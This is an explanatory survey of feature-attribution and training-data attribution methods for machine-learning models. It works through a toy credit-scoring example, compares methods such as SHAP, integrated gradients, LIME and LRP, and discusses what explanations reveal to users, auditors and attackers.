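# Feature attribution and influential training examples: what they explain about a model and what they expose

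## Explaining a prediction by its inputs or by its training data

Feature attribution and training-data attribution are two families of methods for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. A feature attribution method takes a single input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a sentence, and scores each part, or feature, by how much it contributes to the model's output. A training-data attribution method scores the examples used to train the model by how much each one affects the model's behaviour. One common way of dividing a prediction among features goes back to a 1953 result in game theory. Influence functions, a well-known way of scoring training examples, began around 1980 as a tool for finding influential data points in linear regression.

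People use these methods to look for mistakes and bias in a model, to find bad training data and to give reasons for decisions. Anyone who sees an explanation also learns something about the model, and sometimes about the people in its training data.

### A model and its parameters

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether a loan applicant will default. It has a record for each applicant, and the columns of the record are the features: how much of their available credit the person is using, how many serious late payments they have made recently, and so on. A model is a function that turns such a record into a number. The function contains adjustable numbers, the parameters. A very small credit model with two features and three parameters might look like this:

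f = −4 + 3u + 1.2d

The input u is the share of available credit in use, and d is the number of recent serious late payments. The output f is the log odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. An applicant who uses 53 percent of their credit and has one serious late payment gets −4 + 1.59 + 1.2 = −1.21, a default probability of about 23 percent. If the bank refuses everyone above −1.5 (about 18 percent), it refuses this applicant.

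The formula is made up, but the arrangement is normal. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) also involves estimated log odds, a cutoff, and a bank that has to explain a refusal. Its model combines many decision trees, so the effect of heavy credit use can depend on the rest of the record, and nobody can simply read the reasons from the formula.

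The bank sets the parameters by training the model on past borrowers whose outcomes it knows. It chooses a loss, which measures how badly the model's output fits one example. For a borrower who defaulted, the loss is smaller the higher the default probability the model gave. Training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all the examples. The usual procedure for neural networks is gradient descent. A computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates how a slight increase in each parameter would change the batch's average loss, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this until the loss nearly stops falling.

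### Two gradients

A gradient is a list of rates of change, with one entry for each quantity that could vary. Many methods for feature attribution and for finding influential training examples rely on gradients, but the two kinds of method vary different quantities.

The gradient with respect to the input measures how the model's output changes as an applicant's data change and the parameters stay fixed. In the small credit model it is (3, 1.2), so ten more percentage points of credit use add 0.3 to the log odds, and one more serious late payment adds 1.2. These rates are the same for every applicant in a formula this simple, but in a neural network they usually differ between applicants.

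The gradient with respect to the parameters is the rate at which the loss on a fixed example changes as each parameter changes. With the standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes, it is (p − y) times (1, u, d), where p is the model's default probability for that person and y is 1 if they defaulted and 0 if they repaid. For a past borrower with u = 0.5 and d = 1 who defaulted, the model gives p = 0.21, so the gradient is about (−0.79, −0.39, −0.79). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this record pushes all three parameters up, and later applicants with heavy borrowing and a late payment get a worse score because of it. If the same borrower had repaid, the record would have pushed the parameters down, about a quarter as hard. By the end of training, the pushes from all the records balance out, and nobody can tell from the finished parameters what any one borrower contributed.

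### One refusal, explained twice

Feature attribution is meant to show which facts about the refused applicant counted. One approach compares them with someone the bank accepted, called the baseline, and divides the difference in score among the features. If the baseline applicant uses 27 percent of their credit and has no late payments, the gap is 1.98, of which 1.2 comes from the late payment and 0.78 from credit use. If the baseline applicant has the same credit use but one late payment, the gap is 0.78, all of it from credit use. Changing the baseline therefore changes the main reason for the refusal from the late payment to credit use, even though the refused applicant and the model are the same.

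The same thing happened in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation of credit records. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of their revolving credit. The delinquency contributed most to the gap between this applicant and a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed. Revolving credit use contributed most when the comparison was with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like the applicant's own, and who used 27 percent of their credit on average. The main reason for a refusal can therefore depend on the comparison group, and the official guidance on Regulation B, the US rule on reasons for credit refusals, describes more than one acceptable comparison.

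One can instead ask which past borrowers' records led the model to refuse. Han and Ghosh (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets*, tried this on real home-equity credit data. They picked a person with good credit performance whom the model had classed as a bad risk with 99 percent confidence, and looked for a small set of past borrowers whose removal would reverse the decision. Their procedure fits the model to the data as well as possible while forcing the opposite decision, removes the training record whose fit worsens most compared with the original model, and repeats. The person's record lay among those of past borrowers with bad outcomes, with only a few good ones further away. That is a reasonable explanation of the mistake, though the evidence for it is a plot of the selected records. The procedure normally estimates the effect of each removal without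 retraining the model. On a toy dataset of 100 points, it selected 13 records using estimates and 11 using retraining.

Neither kind of explanation can replace the other, because feature attribution takes the model as fixed, while influence methods examine how the training data shaped it. If the bank's file had contained every past borrower twice, the average loss would be the same for any choice of parameters. Training to the minimum would therefore produce the same model, and every applicant would get the same feature attributions. But deleting one record would leave a copy behind, so the leave-one-out effect (the actual change in an output when the bank retrains without that record) would be about half as large.

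*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same parameters, because a step of gradient descent depends only on an average over a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, data points that can imitate the step a given record produced are extremely rare, so a random draw from ordinary data would almost never find one. Someone forging a training history would therefore need strange-looking data, but the parameters alone still do not establish which data produced them.

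Similarly, if the most influential past borrower had both heavy credit use and late payments, that record's high influence score doesn't show which of the two affected the prediction. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) describes a hybrid method that highlights the important features inside the influential training examples. In the paper's small user study, practitioners had to find a misleading pattern that the researchers had planted in the training data, and the hybrid helped them most.

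### What a faithful explanation would be faithful to

An observer may want to know how the output varies with the input, what in the training data made the model this way, or what computation happens inside it. The sum 3u + 1.2d could come from two multiplications, a big lookup table, or a network that first computes an internal signal for financial stress. All three give the same outputs, so a method that uses only outputs will explain them identically. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat inputs, training data and internal components as separate targets of attribution, and argue that one alone is not enough to understand a model. In their hypothetical example, the feature scores for a prediction give no sign that the model relies on a sensitive attribute, while a group of neurons inside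 it encodes a biased pattern.

Most of the explanations discussed here are post-hoc. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes post-hoc explanations, which an auxiliary method produces after training, from directly interpretable models, such as small decision trees, which need no such method. The three-parameter credit formula is directly interpretable. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can be wrong about the model.

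Researchers use the word faithfulness for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility for how convincing people find it. Suppose the bank's letter blames the late payment, and readers are convinced because they expect such letters to mention late payments. If the score would hardly have changed without the late payment, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that this combination may be the worst case, since explanations can have legal consequences. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models. As of November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation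 problem.

### Who is looking, and what they can reach

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argued in *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) that calling a system interpretable is of little use without saying for whom, and they went through a loan application role by role. Four observers are enough for most purposes: the person affected, the developer, the outside auditor and the attacker.

The person affected can be either the refused applicant or a past borrower whose record helped to train the model. The applicant wants to contest the decision or to know what to change before applying again. The past borrower may not know that the bank used the record, and may want it deleted. The developer wants to find errors and improve the model. The auditor wants to know whether the whole system obeys the law, which is hard to judge from one refusal. These aims can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues note that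 a lender may worry about applicants gaming a system they understand too well. In an example from Arya and colleagues, a loan officer checks a recommendation by looking at similar people whom the bank approved. If these are real past borrowers, the officer's explanation consists of their records.

The attacker wants to copy the model or learn something about the people in its data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) consider an attacker who submits a record, receives the prediction and its explanation, and tries to work out whether the record was in the training set. The bank may not be able to tell this query from any other.

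What each observer can do depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, a person can choose inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the intermediate values the network computes. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including parameters and gradients. "Outside-the-box" access covers the surrounding material: training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

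Much feature attribution needs only the model's outputs, since anyone who can query the model can change an input and see whether the score changes. Computing the input gradient directly requires the parameters. Influence methods normally need both the parameters and the training data, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even white-box access typically doesn't include the data.

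Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested how well an outsider could attribute predictions to training examples with the full training data but without the model. They trained stand-in models on the same data, computed attribution scores on the stand-ins, and checked the scores against 50 retrained copies of the real model, a small image classifier. Agreement in ranking, where 1 is perfect, was 0.32 for a stand-in with the same design as the real model and 0.10 for one with a different design. Training the mismatched stand-in to imitate the real model's outputs raised agreement only to 0.11. Two models can evidently give similar answers that depend on different training examples, which makes influence analysis harder for someone who can only query the model.

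Outsiders have often had the least access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical white-box investigator is the model's owner, the typical grey-box investigator is a firm that deploys someone else's model, and the typical black-box investigator is an external regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) described black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) reported in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often could not examine a model's internals and had days rather than weeks for the work. Output-only access still has an advantage, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* stresses, because the results show how the actual system behaves, whatever happens inside it.

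A service can keep every parameter of its model secret and still expose information about the model by returning gradients as explanations. For this reason, *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) separates what an attacker knows about the model from what the service returns. For the small credit model, the input gradient is (3, 1.2), which gives two of the model's three parameters.

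The evidence includes mathematical proofs, controlled tests in which the researchers knew the right answer beforehand, case studies of particular models, and experiments on whether explanations help people. The evidence on exposure comes mainly from attacks that researchers have carried out, and from what information deployed systems and the law make available, and to whom.

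## Theory: how feature-attribution methods divide a prediction among inputs

In the small credit model, f = −4 + 3u + 1.2d, each feature contributes its weight times its distance from the baseline. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved that five attribution methods all give this answer for a linear model with a baseline of zero. For other models the methods can disagree, and a function of two variables is enough to show why.

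Suppose a lender's risk score gives one point for a recent serious late payment (x₁) and one point for using all available credit (x₂), up to a maximum of one:

f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

An applicant with both problems, at (1, 1), scores 1, as does an applicant with only one. The baseline applicant, at (0, 0), has neither problem and scores 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a tiny neural network that computes this function to show how common methods can miss features that matter. For the applicant with both problems, the gradient gives each feature zero, and so does removing one feature at a time. Shapley values and integrated gradients give each feature one half, although all four calculations are correct.

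### Following the slope

The simplest score is the input gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes with feature i. One forward pass through the model computes the output, and one backward pass uses the chain rule to compute the gradients for all the features, however many there are. For an image classifier, people usually display the absolute values of the gradients as an image called a saliency map.

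At (1, 1) the two features add up to 2, well above the maximum, so a small change in either leaves the score at 1 and both gradients are 0. A gradient can also understate a feature's effect where the function isn't perfectly flat. If f = 1 − e^(−5x), the output rises from 0 to about 0.99 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.03.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, which takes almost no extra computation. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the feature were zero. Ancona and colleagues show how it differs from the gradient alone, using a formula for a person's capital in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts in two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an additional dollar would add more to the final capital in the second investment.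 But if the person has $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the final capital comes from the first.

Multiplying by the input gives any feature with the value zero a score of zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If the image format stores black as 0, the ball's pixels always score 0. For the capped risk score, gradient times input is again 0 for both features because the slopes are 0.

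Smilkov and colleagues were mainly concerned with noise. They followed the slope for one pixel while changing the whole image too slightly for a person to notice, and it fluctuated sharply. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient each time and takes the average:

(1/n) × Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x + noise

They judged the pictures by eye, preferred noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples, which requires about 50 forward and backward runs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at each point is the original model's average over nearby inputs. Some software instead averages the gradients' absolute values, which is also the definition Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues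 (2026) use in *DeepLeak*, and the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

SmoothGrad barely helps with the capped score. With 20 percent noise, only about one noisy copy in 5,000 scores below the maximum, where the slope is 1, so each feature gets an attribution of about 0.0002.

### Removing one feature at a time

Occlusion does without slopes. It replaces one feature with its baseline value bᵢ, runs the model again, and records the drop:

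f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

With d features, this takes d + 1 forward runs and no access to the model's internals. For images, the usual procedure is to slide a grey square across the picture and record the drop at each position. Ancona and colleagues noted in 2017 that elaborate versions could take hours for one image, and that the size of the square strongly affected the result. In their example, only the larger squares identified the main subject.

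The capped score shows how the size of the "square" can matter. Removing only the late payment leaves the score at 1, because the credit use is enough to reach the cap, and removing only the credit use also leaves it at 1. Removing both lowers the score to 0, so a "square" that covered both features would receive an attribution of 1.

### Averaging over every order

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 result was about dividing a joint payoff among players. Applying it to a model means treating the features as the players. The method starts from the baseline, switches the features to the applicant's values one by one, and records how much the output changes at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each feature.

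The two features in the capped score can be added in either order. If the late payment comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and the credit use then adds nothing. If the credit use comes first, the reverse happens. Each feature's average contribution is therefore 1/2.

For the general formula, let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present, minus the output when none are. The Shapley value of feature i is

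φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Absent features take their baseline values here, though there are other ways to fill them in, and the choice can change the result. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2^d sets. That is 4 runs for two features and more than a million for 20.

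Shapley values satisfy four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This is the same property as completeness.
- Symmetry: two features that always add the same amount get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if one model's output is a weighted sum of two others', its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

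No other formula satisfies all four axioms. To see why, consider a v that is 1 when every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never change v, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give them equal shares of the 1. As Sarpong and Commey explain, every possible v is a unique weighted sum of these simple functions, so linearity fixes the scores for every model.

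The capped score, for example, is the simple function that needs only x₁, plus the one that needs only x₂, minus the one that needs both, so the late payment's score is 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the same values from different requirements. They considered explanations of the form g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d, where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Several existing methods share this form. They required g to match the model's output at the actual input (local accuracy) and absent features to get a score of zero (missingness). They also required that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever else is present, the feature's score does not fall (consistency). Only Shapley values satisfy all three requirements. This uniqueness holds only for a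 given v, however, so two analysts who fill in absent features differently can get different scores, each uniquely correct for the v used.

### Averaging the slope along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, kept the gradient but stopped measuring it only at the input. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x and averages the slope along the way:

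(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

In practice the computer takes evenly spaced points on the line, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients, and multiplies each feature's average by that feature's difference from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the scores within 5 percent of f(x) − f(b). A user can compare the two and add more points if they don't match.

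For the capped score, the point a fraction α along the line is (α, α), where the score is min(2α, 1). The slope for each feature is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this average by the feature's distance from the baseline, which is 1, gives each feature 1/2. Completeness holds for any model that is smooth enough because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the slopes times the steps add up to the total change in the output.

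Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method with axioms too. Besides completeness, dummy and linearity, they require:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline, they get equal scores.

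The plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom. If an applicant has no credit problem and x₁ rises from 0 to 2, the capped score rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at x₁ = 2 is 0, so the gradient attributes none of the change to x₁.

The uniqueness result for integrated gradients is narrower than the one for Shapley values. Many paths lead from the baseline to the input, and each divides the same total differently. Among methods that use a single path, only the straight line preserves symmetry. Shapley values also preserve it, but they average over several paths, one for each order of switching features, and each path runs along the edges of a box. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the straight-line method from other sets of axioms. In Sarpong and Commey's view, results like these make integrated gradients a natural choice within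 its class, but the method still depends on assumptions.

The two methods agree on the capped score only because the applicant's two values are equal. At (1, 3), the score reaches its maximum a quarter of the way along the line from the baseline, so integrated gradients gives 1/4 to x₁ and 3/4 to x₂. The Shapley values are still 1/2 each, since either feature alone is enough to reach the maximum. The methods differ more in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to x₁, which is the smaller value all along the line, while the Shapley values are still 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

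Because of implementation invariance, integrated gradients gives the same attributions for two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways, even though it needs access to the parameters. This may be useful to someone who wants an account of a decision, because the reasons don't depend on irrelevant details of the software. But the axiom excludes information about how a network computes its outputs, which is what someone studying the computation itself needs.

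### What the zeros and the halves are good for

An applicant with both problems may want to know what to fix. Clearing the late payment alone would not lower the capped score, and neither would paying down the credit alone. If the applicant can change only one thing, attributions of 0 and 0 are right. The gradient also gives the right answer for small changes.

Scores of 1/2 and 1/2 are more useful to an auditor who wants to know where the applicant's point came from, because they account for the whole difference from the baseline and give equal credit to two features with the same effect. Reporting zeros would give no reasons for a refusal.

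But the halves don't show that either problem alone was enough. Sarpong and Commey work through f = x₁x₂, a score that rises only when both problems are present. At (1, 1) with the same baseline, both methods again give 1/2 and 1/2, but fixing either problem brings this score down to 0. Occlusion gives 1 and 1 for this score and 0 and 0 for the capped score. An applicant who received only the halves couldn't tell whether fixing one problem would help, so an explanation meant to guide action should also include the result of removing each feature. Ancona and colleagues proved, for the methods they compared, that one number per feature can predict the effect of removing any group of features only when the model behaves linearly.

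### Fitting a simple model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method, LIME, that needs nothing but the model's outputs. It approximates the model near one input with a linear formula and uses the formula's weights as scores. The steps are:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
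2. Make many copies of the input with random parts missing, and run the model on each.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Choose a small number K of parts, and find the linear formula in those parts that best fits the outputs, counting each copy's squared error according to its weight.

The method runs the model once for each copy. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop, but explaining one from an image network took about 10 minutes. Dividing the input into parts also limits what the method can find. If a model classifies photographs as "retro" because they have a sepia tint, the presence or absence of particular patches will not explain the prediction.

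LIME's result for the capped score depends on σ. Suppose D² is the number of missing features and the four possible copies appear equally often. If a copy with one feature missing has weight r, the copy with both missing has weight r², and the best-fitting formula gives each feature r/(1 + r). As σ increases, the neighbourhood widens and r rises from near 0 to near 1, so each feature's score rises from near 0, the score occlusion gives, to near 1/2. At r = 1/2, each feature gets 1/3. Without the value of σ, a reader can't tell where on that range a LIME score lies.

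Lundberg and Lee noticed that one particular choice of weights makes this kind of regression produce Shapley values exactly. If k of the d features are present in a copy, the weight is

(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or none are, which means that the formula has to match the model exactly in those two cases. Copies with nearly everything or nearly nothing present count for much more than those in the middle. With ten features, a copy with one feature present has 70 times the weight of a copy with five.

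They called this method Kernel SHAP. SHAP is their name for Shapley values where v is the model's expected output given the features that are present. Kernel SHAP recovers the exact values if it uses every possible copy. Usually it estimates them from a sample, and the user chooses how many times to run the model. A simpler alternative is to pick random orders and average the changes, but each order takes as many runs as there are features, which is 10,000 for an image of 100 by 100 pixels.

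Knowing the type of model can eliminate most of this computation. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. For collections of decision trees, which are common in credit scoring, a later method, TreeSHAP, computes exact values in a number of steps proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5 need roughly 80,000 steps, regardless of the number of features. TreeSHAP requires access to the trees, so someone who can only query the model can't use it.

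### Passing the score back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and hands it back through a neural network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share, called relevance, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to how much each one contributed to its total. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

The ε version adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Computing the attributions takes only one forward and one backward pass.

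Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε rule is the same as gradient times input in networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The capped score is such a network, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). At (1, 1) the ReLU's output is 0, so the rule assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 and none to the features.

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids this by passing back differences from a baseline run. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the quantity inside the ReLU falls by 2 and the ReLU's output falls by 1, so DeepLIFT credits each feature with half of its change, or 1/2. The method gains speed but loses implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks with identical outputs for which DeepLIFT and LRP give different scores.

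Grad-CAM is specific to convolutional image networks, whose later layers hold coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid, adds the grids together using these averages as weights, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to the image's size. This takes one forward and one backward pass. The result shows roughly where the evidence for a class lies, but its values don't normally add up to the output.

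The table lists the costs for d features and one baseline, with each method's result for the capped score.

| Method | Model runs | Scores for x₁ and x₂ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 and 0 |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 forward and backward | about 0.0002 each |
| Occlusion | d + 1 forward | 0 and 0 |
| LIME | 1 forward per copy, often thousands | between 0 and 1/2 each |
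| Shapley values, exact | 2^d forward | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1 forward per copy | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 and 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | needs a convolutional network |

### Tokens and passages

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The output to explain is usually the probability of a word or sentence the model has produced, and the features are the tokens or passages before it.

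Each token enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers. A gradient method produces a score for each of these numbers, and the analyst adds them up to score the token. Integrated gradients also needs a baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros. No real word has that embedding, but they argued that it works because training tends to shrink the embeddings of unimportant words towards zero. For a translation model, they needed 100 to 1,000 points on the line between the baseline and the input, more than for images, because the network was highly nonlinear.

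For long documents, scoring whole sentences often makes more sense. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this with a procedure much like LIME's. It repeatedly deletes a random half or so of the sentences in the context and computes the probability the model now assigns to its original response. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the log odds of that response based on which sentences were present. The fitting method, Lasso, sets small weights to exactly zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, even when the context is long.

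In one example, Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica using a 98-sentence text. The procedure needed 32 runs, whereas deleting the sentences one at a time would have taken 98. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability, and the effect of deleting both was close to the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone, so a linear formula fitted well.

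Documents often repeat information, and these cases are closer to the capped score. If either of two sentences is enough to support the answer, deleting them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. Random deletion sometimes removes both, so both should get positive weights, but the weights won't show that either sentence alone would have been enough.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the sentences in a model's context that caused a statement from those that support it. The citations a chatbot adds to its answer are normally supporting sources. If the model misread a sentence and stated something false, nothing in the context supports the statement, but deleting the misread sentence would still make the statement less likely. If the model relied on what it had learned in training, no sentence in the context should get a high attribution score.

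Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which each token's representation takes in a weighted mixture of other tokens' representations. These attention weights seem like a ready-made alternative to attribution methods because they are positive, add up to one, and are already computed by the model. Critics objected that quite different attention weights can lead to the same or nearly the same prediction, so the weights can't be its unique explanation. In Sarpong and Commey's account of the dispute, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the middle position that attention is one plausible explanation among several, and that researchers should test whether it is plausible for the model in question.

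Attention weights also leave out much of the computation, because they measure how much one position draws from another but not what the network does with that information afterwards. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar objection in 2017 about older translation networks, where a word could affect the output by routes other than attention. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to track how information mixes across positions through the whole network, but it still ignores the other operations.

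Relevance propagation covers those operations, but it needs new rules for transformers. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and the simple LRP rule cannot divide credit between them. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the blocks between them that process each token separately. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) supplies rules for attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient form of AttnLRP that multiplies the input by a modified gradient. This form scores every token in the context in one backward run, which is ordinary except for small changes at the nonlinear units, the attention layers and the layers that rescale the signal.

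*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP needs to assign relevance to a token's position in the text as well as to the token itself. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes LRP easier to apply to new architectures. It attaches LRP's rules to the elementary operations that the software already records for computing gradients, so nobody has to write a separate version for each kind of network.

It is hard to say which of these methods is best, partly because the obvious test, removing one part of the input at a time and measuring the effect, is unreliable. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares relevance scores with the results of this test. But when two passages repeat each other, removing either one alone can have no effect even though the model uses that text, so a method whose scores differ from the test results could be more informative. For now, the choice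 depends largely on access. Someone with the model's parameters can run AttnLRP or one of its successors with a single backward pass, while an outside auditor who can obtain the probability of a fixed response can use random deletion.

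## Theory: what is proved about the limits of feature attributions

Suppose a risk score depends only on the share of available credit that a person uses, x. The baseline applicant uses none and scores 0, and a refused applicant uses all of it and scores 1. A complete method has to give x an attribution of 1, because no other feature can share the difference. At least three kinds of model fit these facts:

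- The score rises steadily from 0 to 1. Paying off a little debt would lower the applicant's score.
- The score reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. Paying off a little debt would change nothing.
- The score climbs to 1.5 at x = 0.75 and then falls back to 1. Paying off a little debt would raise the score.

The attribution is 1 each time, so the applicant can't learn from it what paying off some debt would do.

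### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), proved a general version of this for models with many features. They consider a user who sees the attribution but not the model, and who wants to learn about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. The user applies a rule, possibly a random one, that turns the attribution into an answer. The rule's score is its worst-case probability of being right among models whose output rises, plus its worst-case probability of being right among models whose output falls. Tossing a coin scores 1/2 + 1/2 and always answering "rises" scores 1 + 0, so both total 1. They proved that no rule can score above 1 if the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are.

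The theorem assumes a moderately rich class of models, whose functions can bend a few times along each feature. Neural networks easily satisfy this. It also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, since otherwise the model's behaviour there would determine the difference from the baseline.

The proof mainly repeats the one-feature argument for each feature. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, linearity lets the method treat each function separately, and completeness then makes each feature's attribution equal to its function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline. Two models can therefore have identical attributions for every feature even though one rises at the input and the other falls there. A rule that answers "rises" with probability p given these attributions is right with probability p for the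 first model and 1 − p for the second, and these probabilities sum to 1.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't a complete attribution method. It gives the right answer for small enough changes, but how small they must be depends on the model.

A bank's real model may be nothing like the least favourable one, but a user who has only the attribution can't check whether it is. Bilodeau and colleagues also note that researchers have seen many cases where explanation methods fail in practice.

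*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so switching to another method with the same axioms probably won't help much. Scoring groups of features might help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one score per feature cannot represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but that group scores can. For example, the product x₁x₂ needs only a score of 1 for the pair.

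### What the user already knows about the model

More recent theory looks at how much a user must know about a model before an explanation of it is useful. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with the set of models the user considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most five levels. Seeing one prediction rules out some of these models. They call an explanation informative if it rules out a pattern of outputs on other data points that the prediction alone did not.

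If the user knows that the model is linear, one prediction and its gradient determine the whole model. But if the model is only nearly linear, with wiggles too small to matter for any prediction, its slope at a single point could be almost anything, so the gradient is uninformative. Gradients are also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even when their steepness is limited. They become informative when the rate at which the slope can change is limited too.

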